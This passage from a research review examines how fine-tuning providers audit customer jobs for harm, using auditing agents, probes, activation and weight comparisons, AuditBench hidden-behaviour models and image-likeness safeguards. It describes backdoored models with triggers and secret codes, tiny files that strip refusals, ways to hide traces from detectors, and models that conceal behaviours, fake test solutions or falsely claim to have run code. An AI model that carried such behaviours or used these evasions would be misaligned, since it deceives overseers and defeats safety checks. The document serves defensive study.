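|---|---|---|---|
| Special instruction, small file | 10 | 10% | 84% |
| Special instruction, larger file | 1,000 | 0.67% | 31.33% |
| Ten attack lines in an ordinary file | 1,000 | 2.33% | 51% |
| Insecure code with a trigger | 12,000 | 6.33% | 40.33% |
| Secret code, first version | not stated | not stated | 48.67% |
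| Secret code, second version | 20,317 | 14.33% | 34.67% |
| Insecure code | not stated | 11% | not stated |
| Number sequences | not stated | 4.33% | not stated |

On ordinary requests, the benign models' rates ranged from 1.67% to 7.33% and overlapped with the harmful models' rates. A cutoff just above 7.33% would have cleared all five benign models but caught only three of the seven harmful ones with a known rate. The model trained on number sequences had a slightly lower rate than the original GPT-4.1, whose rate was 5.33%.

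Adapted requests separated the models much more clearly because the auditor could learn from the training file what to try. The auditor worked out one of the secret codes after viewing three lines, asked the fine-tuned model a harmful question in that code and got a harmful answer. The original model could not make sense of the same message.

Comparing the two models also showed that fine-tuning had caused the problem. When given the special instruction from the ten-line file, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 84% of requests, while the original model gave none. Without that comparison, the auditor could not have ruled out that the instruction alone would make any model comply.

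### What each tool added

This is the share of harmful audits that the researchers' method flagged with different sets of tools:

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Questioning the models only | 0% | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Reading the data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Reading and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 0.788 |
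| Reading, questioning, fixed benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 0.849 |
| Reading, questioning, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| Reading, questioning, summary of the file | 41.9% | 43.7% | 0.833 |
| All tools except writing programs | 0% | 4.2% | 0.811 |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |

Reading the data was the most useful single tool, and questioning the models without seeing the data was nearly worthless. Reading alone also worked better than combining the two, probably because a persistent questioner can get a harmful answer even from a benign model, which raises the scores of harmless jobs. In one audit, the model trained on Alpaca answered a disguised request for ways to destroy property that the original model had refused.

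The adapted benchmark made the clearest difference. When the auditor could already read and question, adding the fixed benchmark gave a detection rate of 1.9% with no false positives, while adding the adapted one gave 45.3%.

The summary of the whole file mattered for the job that mixed ten attack lines with 990 ordinary ones, because the auditor normally looked at only a few lines. A ten-line file wouldn't have this problem, since the auditor could read every line.

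With all the tools at the 1% setting, the auditor caught every harmful job in at least one of that job's 20 audits. It caught the number-sequence job least often. When it flagged that job, it had often suspected the wording of the prompts, which told the model to reply only with numbers, and used similar wording to get harmful answers.

### Pooling ten audits

Separate audits of the same job often gave different scores, because an auditor can get stuck on a few examples or follow a poor lead. Egler and colleagues therefore ran ten audits of a job and gave the results to another instance of the auditor, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before assigning the final score.

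With only the reading and questioning tools, pooling raised the detection rate from 5.6% to 49.4% with no false positives. At a 5% false positive rate the gain was smaller, from 40.4% to 55.8%. This pattern makes sense if pooling mainly corrects occasional extreme scores. When the provider tolerates no false positives, a single audit that scores a benign job far too high raises the cutoff for every job, and most harmful jobs then fall below it. A final auditor who also sees nine reports with lower scores for that benign job can discount the high one.

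Pooling can't correct a mistake that all ten audits share. If they all miss a trigger, the final auditor has no evidence of it unless it finds some in its own investigation.

### How reliable is the 56.2% figure?

The false positive rates come from 100 benign audits, so "1%" means one false alarm. With all tools, a cutoff of 9 out of 10 flagged 56.2% of the harmful audits and one benign audit. Raising the cutoff to avoid that false alarm would have reduced the detection rate to 6.2%.

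The row above it in the table shows the same fragility. Without the ability to write programs, the auditor's detection rate at 1% false positives was 4.2% instead of 56.2%. But at 5% false positives the two sets of tools performed almost equally (59.5% and 60.1%), and their AUROC was identical. The ability to write programs is therefore unlikely to explain the thirteenfold difference. More probably, a few benign audits scored very high with one set of tools but not the other.

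The combination of reading, questioning and the adapted benchmark looks more dependable, because its detection rate barely changes between false positive rates of 0% and 1%. A provider choosing from this table should probably prefer it, even though 47.7% is a lower detection rate. But it was the best of nine combinations on one set of jobs, so it might do worse on new jobs.

One false alarm in 100 independent trials is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The real uncertainty is larger because the 100 audits covered only five jobs. If the auditor is consistently biased against files about proteins, for example, auditing one protein file 20 times reveals much less about other customers than auditing 20 different files would.

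Some of the false positives were also arguably correct. The auditor's task was to rate how dangerous the finished model was, but the researchers counted a high score as a mistake if the job was not an attack. The model trained on protein data analysed how proteins might be used as weapons, which the original model refused to do, and one audit gave it a risk score of 6. A provider might well want to stop that model, whatever the customer intended. The educational job is similarly ambiguous, although *Conditional misalignment* gives some support to its benign label. Only 0.3% of answers from GPT-4o, the model that Egler and colleagues used for this job, were misaligned, even when the prompts resembled the training data.

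The experiment's biggest limitation for the question of very small files is the size of its datasets. One of the eight harmful jobs used a ten-line file to train GPT-3.5 Turbo. Four others had between 1,000 and 20,317 examples, and the paper does not give the size of the remaining three. The benign files had 1,000 (Alpaca), 1,700 (Kashmiri), 5,000 (proteins), 6,000 (educational code) and 9,944 examples (HelpSteer), so the experiment doesn't measure how often the auditor would flag an honest customer's ten-line file.

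That rate could be higher or lower than 1%. The auditor can read all of a short file and is less likely to find odd lines in it, which could lower the rate. But having only ten examples makes an honest customer's ordinary purpose harder to see, and ten variations on one template can look like a deliberate attempt to train in a particular behavior.

### How many flagged jobs would be harmful?

Even if the 56.2% and 1% figures were exact, most flags would be wrong at realistic rates of misuse. Here is what Bayes' rule implies for 100,000 fine-tuning jobs:

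| | 1 job in 1,000 is harmful | 1 job in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful jobs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful jobs flagged | 56 | 562 |
| Benign jobs flagged | 999 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 5% | about 36% |

If 1 in 1,000 jobs is harmful and the true false positive rate is 5.4%, the top of the range above, only about 1% of flags would be correct. If the rate were 0.1%, 36% of flags would be correct. This experiment had five independent benign jobs, and researchers would need about 3,000, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

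Passing the audit is also weak evidence that a job is harmless. The auditor misses 44 of the 100 harmful jobs, so passing only lowers the chance that a job is harmful from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,260.

Given these numbers, the audit is better suited to choosing which jobs deserve a closer look than to rejecting jobs automatically. The audits would be affordable. At the roughly $1 that Egler and colleagues paid for an audit with reading and questioning, auditing 100,000 jobs would cost $100,000, or about $1,800 for each of the 56 harmful jobs caught. The full set of tools costs more. Having people spend half an hour on each of the 999 false alarms would add about 500 hours of work.

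Pooling ten audits would raise the cost to at least $11 per job, whereas the ten-example jobs that Yoon and colleagues ran on four OpenAI models cost between $0.10 and $1.70 each. A provider might therefore audit every small job once and pool ten audits only when the first raises concern.

### Later work with newer auditors

Claude Sonnet 4 is old by late-2026 standards, and a better auditor should detect more. Egler and colleagues found differences between auditors. With reading and questioning at the 1% setting, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of harmful jobs and Sonnet detected 20.3%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 gave benign jobs suitably low scores but was poor at getting harmful answers from the attack models. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a stronger auditor, although two studies from 2026 each test part of the task.

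In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an auditor that had the finished model but not the data. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. The auditor, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and submitted up to ten guesses. It guessed the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which a helper model writes many text openings for the audited model to continue.

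That improvement came mostly from models trained on documents describing the behaviour. It was modest for models trained on sample conversations, which are closer to what customers upload. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment could not measure a false positive rate. Even the smaller training sets had 6,000 conversations.

The auditor readily found behaviours that appear in nearly every answer. It often missed behaviours that depended on context, because ordinary questions never triggered them. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that gave Anthropic researchers only enthusiastic feedback and treated everyone else normally. The auditor discovered this with a tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user. Some of these messages mentioned working at Anthropic, a detail from the training data. When the auditor sent them back, the model responded with lavish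 praise.

Testing the finished model is an indirect way to recover information that a fine-tuning provider already has. Outsiders who lack the data need a substitute. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), for example, describes an auditor that can compare a fine-tuned model with the original but cannot see the training examples. The auditor works through a fixed list of candidate tasks, and the method assumes that the affected task is on the list.

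Yoon and colleagues tested the opposite situation, giving auditors ten-example training files but not the finished model. They prepared five kinds of training set that contain only harmless text but can weaken a model's refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. Five recent AI models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, then checked the files for hidden malicious intent. The models flagged three of the kinds between 62% and 100% of the time, which suggests newer models are good at spotting some attacks in very small files. They flagged the other two kinds between 0% and 8% of the time.

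One of the two kinds of file they missed looks like it came from an honest customer who wants fewer needless refusals, so there was little in it to find. A fixed test, HEx-PHI, immediately exposed the effect of training on it, with four OpenAI models giving harmful answers to between 55% and 82% of the test's ordinary requests. OpenAI's checks had evidently let these models through, since the researchers could query them, even though the company consistently blocked one of the other kinds of file on GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions.

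An honest customer could do the same damage by accident. Yoon and colleagues also trained a Llama 3.1 model to answer the safe questions it had wrongly refused, which were about 22 of a set of 250. Its needless refusals on the full set fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but its harmful response rate rose from 11.3% to 87.3%. A careful reader would have correctly found no malice in that file, and a provider that relied on the reader would have released the model.

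Reading the data worked better for files like the ten-line one in the auditing experiment. The model trained on that file had a harmful response rate of only 10% on ordinary requests, lower than the rate for one of the larger attacks, and became dangerous only with the special instruction. The newer models flagged files of this kind every time they read them.

A provider that wants to catch both kinds of file has to read the data, test the model, and stop any job that fails either check. That would also increase false alarms. If each check independently flagged 1% of honest customers, about 2% would fail at least one. The true figure for tiny datasets is unknown, because Yoon and colleagues did not give their auditors any legitimate ten-line files to judge.

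## Can measurements inside the model find what tests miss?

A provider has the weights of both the fine-tuned model and the original, so it can do more than question the fine-tuned model and read its answers. It can record the activations behind each answer, compare the two models weight by weight, or train either one further. This access matters most for behaviour that appears only when triggered, because the training that created the behaviour changed the weights even if no test question sets it off.

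### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations instead of on text. The most common kind calculates

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = *w* · h(*x*) + b

Here h(*x*) is the list of activations at one layer after the model reads the last token of request *x*. The list *w* has one number for each activation, and b is a constant. Developers fit *w* and b to requests they have labelled harmful or harmless, then choose a threshold above which the probe flags a request.

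Suppose a model has only two activations, with *w* = (2, −1) and b = −1. A request that produces activations of (3, 1) has z = 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe gives it a 98% probability of being harmful. A request that produces (0, 1) has z = −2 and a probability of 12%. The model computes its activations anyway, so running the probe adds almost no computation.

### Monitoring encoded requests

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests probes against customers who train a model to communicate in an encoding, so that neither the training file nor the later requests look harmful. Its benchmark, CIFR, consists of fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, including seven harmful models that each use a different encoding and six benign ones that cover general instructions, protein analysis and imitation of a stronger model. The benchmark also includes 57 small benign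 fine-tuning jobs, each on a single school or university subject.

The researchers trained one probe on activations from several fine-tuned models at once, including four of the harmful ones. They compared it with three other monitors: OpenAI's moderation tool, a Claude model that no customer had fine-tuned, and the fine-tuned model itself, asked to judge its own input. The instructions for the last two explicitly mentioned encoded messages. This is the share of harmful encoded requests that each monitor flagged:

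| Monitor | Four encodings used to train the probe | Two new encodings of familiar kinds | One encoding of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 0% | 0% and 0.2% | 0% |
| Separate trusted model | 45.8% to 100% | 100% and 80.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned model judging itself | 87.4% to 99.9% | 99.7% and 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Probe | 100% | 96.8% and 99.3% | 99.5% |

The content filter was useless because it could not read the encoded messages. The fine-tuned model could read them and did fairly well, but a provider can't rely on its answers because the customer could have trained it to give wrong ones. The probe was the only monitor that performed well on all seven encodings.

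However, all the encoded requests in the probe's training and evaluation were harmful, so a probe that had only learned to recognise encoded text would have scored just as well. The protein jobs are a partial control, because protein sequences also look nothing like English and the probe was at least 99.9% accurate on the models from those jobs. A better control would be an honest customer who uses a private notation, but CIFR doesn't include one.

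These figures are also per request rather than per fine-tuning job, so even a low false positive rate would eventually flag most honest customers. Each harmful model was trained on more than 20,000 examples, so the study gives no direct evidence about a ten-line file. The study also did not test the probe against attackers who adapt to it, or against the kind of attack that Davies and colleagues demonstrated.

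### Thresholds that stop working

Fine-tuning changes the activations that a probe uses. To measure how much this matters, Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the underlying model with a later public version without changing the probe.

In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison it fell by more than 90%, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

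AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. If an update raises every score by the same amount, harmful prompts still score above harmless ones as often as before, but more harmless prompts cross a fixed threshold. A provider that checked only AUROC after each update would not have noticed a problem.

Most of these updates were developers' own releases, which probably change a model more than a ten-line fine-tuning job would. Still, a provider with thousands of customers has thousands of slightly different models, and one threshold may not suit them all. Shire and Kim's remedy takes little computation. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold, which restored the intended rate in all nine comparisons where they report trying it. But the stored prompts need to resemble the customer's traffic, and prompts from general conversation may differ too much from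 those a protein laboratory sends.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes usefully complement text classifiers in detecting cyber misuse, but that both have difficulty with inputs unlike their training data.

### Comparing activations before and after

A probe needs labelled examples of the harm it is supposed to find. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning doesn't, because anything that changed is a candidate. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through both models. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they calculated

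δⱼ = average over the texts of [hⱼ(fine-tuned model) − hⱼ(original model)]

Software can identify the words that δⱼ makes more likely. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these included "culinary". Steering, which means adding a multiple of δⱼ to the activations while the model writes, produced text that resembled the training data, even in reply to an unrelated request for a joke.

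One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats by training on number sequences, like the owl model of Cloud and colleagues. The translated words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and an AI agent worked out the preference from such results without asking the model any questions. This is only one model, but the measurement inside it exposed a preference that reading the training data had no hope of revealing.

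An agent with the activation differences and five questions identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the 33 models. An agent with 50 questions but no activation differences did so for 39%. Identifying the subject is easier than finding the harm, and a provider that has the training file usually knows the subject already.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by always keeping its representation of cakes slightly active. Mixing in unrelated text reduced the trace, and when half the data was unrelated, the agents mostly failed. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

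*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' outputs instead of their activations and got better results on mixed data. The method lists the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most at each position in a set of ordinary texts, then counts how often each token appears on those lists. It found more relevant tokens than the activation comparison at every mixing ratio tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part training data. On models with many implanted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases.

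### Comparing the weights

A provider can also examine the change in the weights without using the web texts. If the service trains an adapter, that change is the product *BA*. Singular value decomposition splits it into directions and ranks them by how strongly they alter the model's activations.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these directions to monitor requests. They recorded how closely activations on ordinary conversations lined up with each direction, then flagged any request that fell outside the recorded range. On models with a trigger that switched off refusals, the method caught between 93% and 100% of requests containing the trigger and flagged fewer than 1% of benign ones. It did less well on models trained to forget a subject, catching between 36% and 95% of requests about that subject.

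Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared all three approaches on the same models. They trained a small Qwen model in five ways, each with a trigger and a hidden behaviour, such as bringing up whales. They checked how high each method ranked a word describing the behaviour among about 72,000 candidates. For the whale model with a fixed trigger phrase, the output comparison and the best weight comparison both ranked a whale-related word first.

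They also trained versions with a procedure that penalised traces of the behaviour on ordinary text. The whale word dropped to 8,582nd place in the output comparison but stayed first in the weight comparison. Other changes hid the behaviour from the weight comparison but did not affect the other two methods. A customer who only uploads a file can't make such changes, because the provider runs the training. The risk is greater with a service like Tinker, where customers write their own training procedure.

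The study's control models are its most useful part for judging false alarms. For each model with a hidden behaviour, the researchers trained another on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. None of the methods ranked "hate" or the whale words high for the controls. But when the hidden behaviour was complying with harmful requests and the researchers trained an adapter, words about refusing ranked just as high for the control as for the dangerous model. This result showed that training had involved refusals, which would also be true if a customer were training a stricter model. If the researchers had compared the dangerous model only with the original, the result would have looked like a detection.

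A related method tries to subtract ordinary changes before looking for odd ones. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a second model to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models new prompts and measure

score(*x*) = sum over layers of the distance between h(imitation, *x*) and h(suspect, *x*)

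The imitation should pick up a general change of style, so that change adds little to the score, but it cannot learn a behaviour that the ordinary prompts never trigger. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. When the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by score, the quality of the ranking was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and a random order gets 0.18. For a model with a fixed trigger phrase, it was only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

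The method depends on having prompts near the trigger. It would also give a high score to plenty of legitimate behaviour, such as a shop's AI assistant following a special script whenever someone mentions a refund.

### What helped the AuditBench investigator

AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues published in February 2026, tests finding a trace and drawing the right conclusion from it together. Besides the conversational tools, the researchers offered their AI investigator five tools that work inside the model. These included steering towards honesty, software that splits activations into recognisable features, and a language model trained to describe activations in words.

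How much these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the models to have a hidden behaviour and conceal it. On models that learned the behaviour from documents and learned to conceal it by copying evasive answers, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that learned from sample conversations, the tools made almost no difference. Where training had also directly penalised confessions, the investigator did three to four percentage points worse with the internal tools than without them.

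The same pattern held on average across all the tools. The investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. The hardest type is closer to a customer's fine-tuning job, although an ordinary customer wouldn't train a model to resist questioning.

Results in individual cases were more encouraging. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone, in 8 using the recognisable features, and in 14 using the language model that describes activations. A tool that wrote varied openings for the model's answers needed no access to activations and did slightly better, with 15.

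Other tools produced misleading evidence. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the investigator followed up the steered models' confessions to faults they didn't have. In another case, the features correctly pointed to programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about code and never discovered that the model was faking solutions to pass tests.

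None of these tools compared the fine-tuned model with the original. A provider could make that comparison and would also have the training file, so these results probably understate what a provider could do.

### Retraining a small share of the weights

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test whether a model has a hidden behaviour by trying to teach it that behaviour. A model that already has it should need less teaching. They train the suspect model for about 100 steps on a few hundred blatant examples, but update only a random share *p* of the trainable weights. The measure is

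R(*p*) = behaviour score after training a share *p* / behaviour score after training all of them

A value near 1 means the small share was enough. If *p* is too small, no model learns the behaviour, and if it is too large, every model does and the difference disappears.

The result means little without a comparison, so Kane and colleagues use two controls. One is a similar model without the hidden behaviour, trained on the same examples. The other is the model with the hidden behaviour, trained on examples of an unrelated behaviour.

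In the first experiment, the researchers built five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, each with a matching control. Ten standard methods for drawing out the behaviour failed to distinguish the models from their controls. When the researchers retrained 5% of the weights, the model with the hidden behaviour showed more of it than its control in all five pairs. Retraining gave less clear results when they compared the five models with one another. All five were slow to learn laziness, including the one that was secretly lazy.

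It also worked on behaviour that nobody had implanted. An earlier search had found that a Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but had found no prompts that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

The experiment closest to a provider's situation used seven AuditBench models, with the original model they came from as the control. The method separated all seven from the original, even though the retraining examples were related to the hidden behaviour but didn't match it exactly. The researchers had chosen these seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly, so the result is weaker evidence about subtler cases.

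A provider would have to guess the behaviour first and need a new set of examples for each guess. The share of weights needed to reproduce a behaviour also varied. For Gemma 3's tendency to sound distressed, it was 15% to 25% in one experiment and 5% in another. Each run on the small models in the first experiment took between 14 and 89 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, far more computation than training on ten lines. Kane and colleagues did not establish the method's false positive or false negative rate, and they don't claim it is ready for practical audits.

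### From research models to customer jobs

Nearly all of these results come from models in which researchers planted a behaviour and then looked for it. They need a known behaviour to measure success, but this setup makes the task easier. The training used to plant the behaviour is usually narrow, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave clearer traces than a problem that arises more diffusely.

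A ten-line file is narrow, especially if the customer wrote all the lines from one template, but it allows only a few updates to the weights. Minder and colleagues normally used 40,000 examples for their false-fact models and found that using fewer weakened both the trace and the learning. A tiny file that changes a model's behaviour drastically might still leave a strong trace, but none of these studies tested one.

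Legitimate fine-tuning jobs also leave traces in the model. Comparing the original model with one trained on Microsoft's Clippy file might well turn up words associated with sarcasm, which the customer wanted. Since the provider already has the file, a trace is informative mainly when it doesn't match the file's contents, as when training on number sequences left traces related to cats. An AI auditor could check for such mismatches as one more step in the kind of audit that Egler and colleagues ran, although nobody appears to have measured whether this would help.

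For a tiny file, a provider could also adapt the controls in the study by Petrowitsch and colleagues. It would have the original model answer the customer's prompts, train a second model on those answers, and measure both that model and the customer's. Anything that appears in both models comes from the prompts or from fine-tuning itself, and only the rest comes from the customer's answers. The extra training would cost only about as much as the customer's job.

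To reject jobs on this basis, the provider would still need to know how often the measurements wrongly flag honest customers' jobs. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained only six control models, and even a method that correctly cleared six independent legitimate jobs could have a false positive rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. A provider could get a much better estimate, without blocking anyone, by running these measurements on past jobs from customers it has good reason to trust.

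## How does the problem differ for image models?

A harmful text dataset usually differs from a harmless one in its wording or its effect on the model, but photographs of a person may be identical whether the uploader's intent is harmful or not. An advertising agency with a signed release and a stranger with a grudge can upload the same ten portraits to an image service and get the same customised model. The harm occurs later, when someone prompts the model to produce a harmful image.

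### How a model learns a subject from five pictures

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a written prompt. To train one, developers add noise to a real picture, give the model the noisy version with a caption, and adjust the weights so that its reconstruction comes closer to the original. Leaving out a weighting factor, the loss for a picture *x* with caption *c* is

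loss(*x*, *c*) = ‖x̂(α*x* + σε, *c*) − *x*‖²

Here ε is random noise, α and σ set the proportions of picture and noise, and x̂ is the model's reconstruction. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between the reconstruction and the original.

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that three to five casual pictures are enough to teach an image model a particular subject. Every picture had the same caption, such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string of letters that the model associates with almost nothing. The model can already generate dogs from every side, so training only has to connect the rare string with whatever distinguishes this dog. A prompt for "a [V] dog" in a new place then produces an image of the same dog there.

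Training on so few pictures can make the model forget what other dogs look like, or copy the poses in the photographs. Ruiz and colleagues countered both problems by having the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs and training on those as well:

total loss = loss(customer's picture, "a [V] dog") + λ × loss(generated picture, "a dog")

With λ, the weight of the second part, set to 1, about 1,000 training steps took five minutes on one graphics processor. If each step used one of five pictures, the model would train on each picture about 200 times.

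### The FLUX Pro service and what replaced it

Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the FLUX image models, sold this kind of training as a hosted service in 2025. The company's *Announcing the FLUX Pro Finetuning API* (2025) lists persons, pets, clothing, stickers and styles among the things customers could teach the model. One customer, the publisher BurdaVerlag, used the service to illustrate its children's brand Lissy PONY. According to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs' new API lets users finetune Flux Pro models*, the service accepted 1 to 20 pictures, and the company recommended at least five. Customers chose between character, product, style and general modes, and training ran for 300 steps by default. If a customer chose "character", the company could infer that the pictures showed a figure of some kind, but not whether it was a cartoon or a real person.

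The service ended on October 31, 2025, according to Black Forest Labs' *Release Notes* (2026), which gives no reason. One plausible reason is that newer models can copy a subject without any training. Microsoft's *FLUX.1 Kontext [pro]*, a catalogue page for a model from June 2025, advertises character, style and object reference "without any finetuning". FLUX 3 Image, released in October 2026, accepts up to ten reference pictures per request.

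Black Forest Labs opened a different service in April 2026, which is still in beta. Its *FLUX.2 LoRA Inference* explains that customers train an adapter with their own tools, upload the finished file and then send prompts to the company's servers. The company never receives the training pictures. fal still hosts training, and its *Training FLUX.2 LoRAs* describes how customers upload a compressed folder of pictures and click a button to start.

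A provider therefore has different evidence depending on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Example | Evidence before use | Evidence during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted training | FLUX Pro service (ended), fal | training pictures | prompts and outputs |
| Hosted adapter | Black Forest Labs' beta | the adapter's weights | prompts and outputs |
| Reference pictures | FLUX 3 Image | none | pictures, prompt and output together |
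| Openly available model | FLUX 3 Image Klein | none | none, if users run it themselves |

Reference pictures are the easiest case to judge because the provider receives the photographs and the prompt describing their use in the same request. When a model is fine-tuned on photographs of a person, the prompt may come months later and refer to the person only by a made-up word, so a filter that looks for names in prompts would miss the reference.

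### What a set of pictures can show

Some uploads settle the question at once. Software can calculate a perceptual hash of a picture, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the file, and compare it with the codes of known child sexual abuse images. A match justifies rejecting the job and reporting it. But Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, point out that such databases cannot flag newly generated material. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

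A provider can use a classifier to look for nudity or violence in pictures that are in no database. According to OpenAI, its public moderation filter checks both text and images for sexual content and violence, but its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. Nudity in the upload also doesn't prove bad intent, since an art school might train a model on life drawings.

Ordinary portraits don't show whether the person pictured agreed or what the customer plans to do. They are about as likely to come from a customer with harmful intent as from one without it, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Small details may shift the ratio a little. Ten studio portraits with matching light look more like a commissioned job than ten screenshots from a social media page do, although a small business owner might well send screenshots of her own page. Styles raise a similar but milder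 problem, because twenty illustrations don't show whether the customer owns the rights to them.

A post-training check doesn't distinguish the agency from the stranger either. Testers could ask each finished model for nude pictures of the person it was trained to depict. The result would depend mainly on what the underlying model can draw and how well its safeguards hold, so both customers' models would pass or both would fail. For text models, testing the effect of training often makes up for not knowing the customer's intent. It doesn't here, because training produces a good likeness whatever the customer plans to do with it.

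### Consent rules

Providers have mostly dealt with this by writing rules. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), revised in August, prohibits realistic sexual, degrading, fraudulent or otherwise abusive depictions of a real person without that person's "verified, documented, and informed consent". It doesn't specify who verifies the consent or how, and it describes no identity check.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, reviewed the rules of Civitai and Hugging Face, two websites where people share models and adapters. Their findings date from around the start of 2025, and either site may have changed its rules since:

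| | Black Forest Labs (August 2026) | Civitai (early 2025) | Hugging Face (early 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people in sexual or suggestive pictures | only with verified consent | prohibited | only with explicit consent |
| Adapter of a real person, with ordinary sample pictures | no specific rule, but unlawful use of a likeness prohibited | no explicit ban | only with explicit consent |
| Proof of consent before upload | no procedure described | not required | not required |
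| Other recourse | email address for reports | people can request removal of their likeness | users can report a model |

Hugging Face had the strictest wording, but none of the model pages that Hawkins and colleagues examined there mentioned consent. Civitai's rules governed only the pictures on display, so an uploader could share an adapter capable of making sexual images as long as the sample pictures were innocent. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that platforms require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a person. This would burden honest customers who use old or archive photographs, but it is one of the few measures that directly addresses whether the person consented.

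### Filters where the service runs

A hosted service can also filter what customers do with the likeness. In its *Responsible AI Development Policy* (2025), Black Forest Labs promises to filter prompts, uploads and outputs, with the qualification "when law requires". Since June 2026, the company has given a reason, such as "Sexual Content", when it blocks something, and it distinguishes between refusing a request and withholding a finished picture.

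An output filter for sexual content can block the most damaging use of a stolen likeness without identifying the person. It is less useful when an image is harmful only because it is fake. For example, a filter for nudity or violence would not flag a fake photograph of a local doctor holding a bottle of diet pills.

There seems to be no independent test of how well a hosted image service screens training pictures. The nearest evidence is Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), which reports tests of the models themselves. The company hired a testing firm, Cinder, to try about 3,800 prompts on its five openly available FLUX.2 models and on competing models. All the prompts were attempts to obtain child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate pictures of identifiable people, either by generating a new picture or by changing an uploaded one. Human labellers judged the results.

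The FLUX.2 models produced violating pictures less than a tenth as often as other popular open models. Safety training after the main training had reduced the rate by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions. The company published only rates relative to the worst model tested, Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can't tell how often any model failed. Further tests with Cinder suggested that ordinary moderation in a deployed service would remove nearly all the remaining failures.

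Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation did not measure how well these safeguards work after fine-tuning or adding an adapter. This is the most important missing result for a provider that accepts customers' adapters.

### Removed concepts can return

Research on older image models gives reason for concern. In concept unlearning, developers train an image model to forget a concept, such as a celebrity's face or violent imagery. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the concept stays forgotten after the model is fine-tuned on harmless pictures.

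They applied seven removal methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one task, they removed 100 celebrities, fine-tuned the model on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities, and used recognition software to check whether it could draw the removed ones again. In another, they removed self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, and a classifier counted unsafe pictures. These are the shares of test pictures that showed the removed content:

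| Removal method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Unsafe content, before | Unsafe content, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | not tested | not tested |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 64.9% | 67.0% |
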